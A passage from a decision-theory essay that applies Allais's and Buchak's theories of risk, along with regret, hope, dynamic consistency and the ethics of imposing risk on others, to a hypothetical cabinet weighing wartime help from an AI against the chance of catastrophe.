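Allais didn't think Savage's original answers were mistaken. In his Nobel lecture, Allais (1988) argued that expected utility theory neglects how far the psychological values of the possible outcomes spread around their average. Someone might reasonably accept a worse average to reduce that spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his rule that adjusts a gamble's expected utility for its standard deviation and its skewness, which measures how lopsided the outcomes are.

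In a simplified version that ignores skewness, suppose C is twice D and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. Measured in units of D, accepting the AI's help then has an expected loss of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.98, while refusing has a certain loss of 1. The ministers should refuse if they penalise the gamble by more than about a fifth of its standard deviation.

Allais also argued that people shouldn't judge each chance separately, because the value of an 11% chance of a fortune depends on whether the other 89% brings the same fortune or nothing. He pointed out that the people he surveyed in 1952 had good training in probability. After analysing their answers in the 1970s, he concluded that expected utility theory couldn't explain the choices of any of them. This shows that well-informed people depart from the theory, but not that they are right to do so. Savage, who was also an expert,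 decided that his own departure from it had been a mistake.

Mongin concludes that Allais had real reasons for his preferred choices, but that they don't make those choices the only rational ones. Consistency doesn't determine how much someone should care about certainty, any more than it determines how much they should value an extra franc. Mongin also finds in Allais's work the more demanding idea that rational people follow general rules they are prepared to defend. A minister could defend a rule of avoiding the worst outcome, but would find it harder to defend a rule of taking larger risks whenever an adviser calls defeat "certain".

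Allais's description of prudence also favours refusal. Quoted by Clark in *Allais Paradox*, he wrote that prudent people begin by "fixing a maximum loss" and then compare their expected gain with their chance of ruin. If defeat is within the ministers' limit and catastrophe is beyond it, only the AI's help can ruin them. They could use this rule to justify the gamble if they also considered defeat ruin. But then D would be almost as large as C, and they could justify a high risk without giving certainty any extra weight.

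### Buchak's theory and the 29% threshold

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a more developed alternative to expected utility theory. She argues that rational people may care about features of an option as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she rejects both Savage's view that Allais's choices are irrational and attempts to reconcile them with expected utility theory by redescribing the outcomes.

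Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts with the worst outcome an option could bring and adds the possible improvements on it. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by x, the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak instead multiplies it by r(x), where r is a risk function reflecting the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the two theories agree. If r(x) = x², the person is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%.

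Let victory have a utility of 0, defeat −1 and catastrophe −2. Refusing the AI's help has a value of −1, since nothing better than defeat can happen. Accepting it starts at −2 and offers an improvement of 2 with probability 1 − p, so its value is

−2 + 2 × (1 − p)²

The cabinet should accept if this is greater than −1, which requires

(1 − p)² > 0.5

and therefore p < 0.293. The acceptance threshold is about 29%, compared with 50% under expected utility theory.

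The same risk function produces Allais's original answers whenever 500 million francs has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of 100 million. A leading defence of those answers therefore implies that the cabinet should refuse risks between 29% and 50% that expected utility theory would let it accept. Refusal has the better worst case, as the sure prize does in Allais's problem, so a minister who gambles to escape a sure loss gives up that advantage.

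Buchak's theory also allows people to seek risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives the square root of x as an example of a risk-seeking function.

| Size of catastrophe | Threshold with r(x) = x² | Expected utility | Threshold with r(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.25D | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| C = 2D | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| C = 4D | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| C = 10D | 5.1% | 10% | 19% |
| C = 100D | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

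A minister with the square-root function would accept a 60% risk when C is twice D. But that function can't produce Allais's answers, whatever utilities the prizes have, so he couldn't cite those answers in his defence. A more complicated function could make him cautious near certainty and bold elsewhere, and so produce both his choice and Allais's answers. He would still need to explain why anyone should have that attitude to risk.

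The cautious function gives almost no extra weight to the certainty of defeat. If the chance of defeat falls from 100% to 95%, the threshold falls only from 29.3% to 29.2%, whereas prospect theory predicts a drop of about 13 percentage points.

Nobody knows what life under the enemy would be like, so the loss from defeat is itself uncertain. Suppose defeat is equally likely to bring a loss of 0.5 or 1.5. The average loss is still 1, but the worst case of refusing is now worse, so the cautious minister's threshold rises to 39%, which is still well below 50%. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics who raise a related difficulty about the prizes in Allais's problem.

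### Regret, hope and the loss of later choices

Another way to defend a choice is to keep expected utility theory but describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who turns down a sure fortune and then wins nothing also ends up with regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how including this makes Allais's answers consistent with the theory, but warns that the same move could excuse any violation. The ministers therefore need a test. A difference belongs in D or C if it would remain however the adviser worded the briefing, and otherwise it shouldn't affect the decision.

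Regret passes this test, since people really would suffer from it. If the ministers would spend years under occupation wishing they had accepted the AI's help, D might rise from 1 to 1.2 and the threshold from 50% to 60%. But they would feel much the same if defeat had been only 95% likely and then happened. Regret is therefore a reason to consider defeat worse, not to give its certainty extra weight. Survivors of a catastrophe might also regret passing up a certain, lesser loss. If that raised C from 2 to 2.5 and D stayed at 1, the threshold would fall to 40%.

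Hope is a better defence of the certainty effect, because even a small chance of victory may allow people some hope, which certain defeat would rule out. If the AI's help would let people live through the coming months with hope instead of despair, that is a real benefit, but it lasts only until they learn the result. If it were worth 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from defeat, the threshold would rise from 50% to 52.5%, though dread of the AI could cancel out the benefit. The ministers must also avoid counting the value of a possible victory twice, since it is already in the calculation.

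A minister who might call certain defeat a different kind of loss because it ends all later choices should count that loss in D whatever the odds, since a defeat that was 95% likely would end them just as completely. The loss belongs in C too. Suppose later choices are worth another 0.5. If both outcomes would end them, D becomes 1.5, C becomes 2.5 and the threshold is 60%. But a defeated people may still negotiate, emigrate or rebel. If defeat destroys only half the value of those choices, D is 1.25 and the threshold is back to 50%. Refusing today may also leave the cabinet free to accept next week, while accepting may be impossible to undo.

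### How someone could exploit the cabinet

Preferences that change between planning and acting can also cost money. Suppose the AI is already connected to the army, has orders to take over if war comes, and can do no harm before then. As in the earlier peacetime example, the chance of war is 25%, and the risk of catastrophe if the AI takes over is 60%.

Ministers who choose as prospect theory predicts would pay a contractor a small fee to disconnect the system. If war began, they would pay again to reconnect it, spending two fees to end up with the arrangement they started with. If peace lasted, they would have paid to disconnect a system that nobody would have used. Either way, they would have done better to leave it connected.

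Ministers can avoid this by predicting their own change of mind, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. They would foresee reconnecting the system, so they wouldn't pay for a disconnection they could reverse. They might pay to destroy the connection instead. But they would then prefer to commit before learning whether war will come, even if waiting did no harm. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who follows expected utility theory never has a reason to avoid free information.

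The alternative is resolute choice, in which the ministers make a plan and keep to it. They would disconnect the system and leave it disconnected when war came. A critic could ask why a peace that is no longer possible should still influence them. Mongin recounts that the economist Mark Machina defended preferences like Allais's by rejecting some of the principles behind such criticisms. Machina held that a risk people have already run can still matter to what they should do next.

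This reply protects the ministers from the contractor, but it doesn't justify accepting a 60% risk. Resolute ministers would keep their peacetime promise and refuse the AI's help. Sophisticated ministers might still accept it in wartime, but only because they had expected to and hadn't bound themselves to refuse.

Buchak's theory has a similar problem in reverse. With r(x) = x², the highest risk at which the cabinet would accept the AI's help is 46% in peacetime and 29% once war begins. At a 40% risk, it would therefore plan to accept the help and then refuse it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed objection to theories that reject the independence axiom.

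### Choosing a risk attitude for other people

Even if a minister is entitled to take bold risks with his own future, it doesn't follow that he is entitled to take them with other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a risk function can describe how someone divides concern among their possible future selves. A bold person favours the selves who do well over those who do badly, but all of them are that person's own future selves. A leader with the same attitude exposes other people to the bad outcomes, and they may not share his boldness.

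Some people would suffer in an AI catastrophe but not in a defeat. The faction of 10 million people, for example, has 90 million neighbours. If the enemy has no designs on the neighbours, refusing the AI gamble does them no harm, while accepting it exposes them to catastrophe with probability p. That couldn't be a good gamble for them, whatever their attitude to risk. The ministers could argue that the enemy would attack the neighbours next, or that saving the faction justifies endangering the neighbours, but they couldn't claim that the neighbours might reasonably have chosen this risk for themselves.

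The faction's citizens face both dangers but may disagree about how much risk to take. When C is twice D, citizens with the cautious function would refuse a 40% risk and those who follow expected utility theory would accept it, so the ministers can't act on both attitudes.

Some philosophers think public decisions about catastrophic risks should be especially cautious. One proposal gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over every lesser concern. If refusing the AI's help carried no risk of catastrophe, the cabinet would then have to refuse whenever accepting carried any risk at all. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson objects that such rules can be far too sensitive to trivial differences in value. They are also too sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If refusing help left a 1% risk of catastrophe from the enemy's AI, and accepting it lowered the total risk to 0.99%, the cabinet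 would have to accept, however mild the defeat it was avoiding.

The ministers don't need such a strict rule to reject a 60% risk when C is twice D. Accepting would then be worse for the faction's citizens than refusing, both on average and in the worst case. Its only advantage would be a 40% chance of losing nothing. A person might stake their own life on those odds, but a leader would struggle to justify the gamble to citizens who had no say in it.
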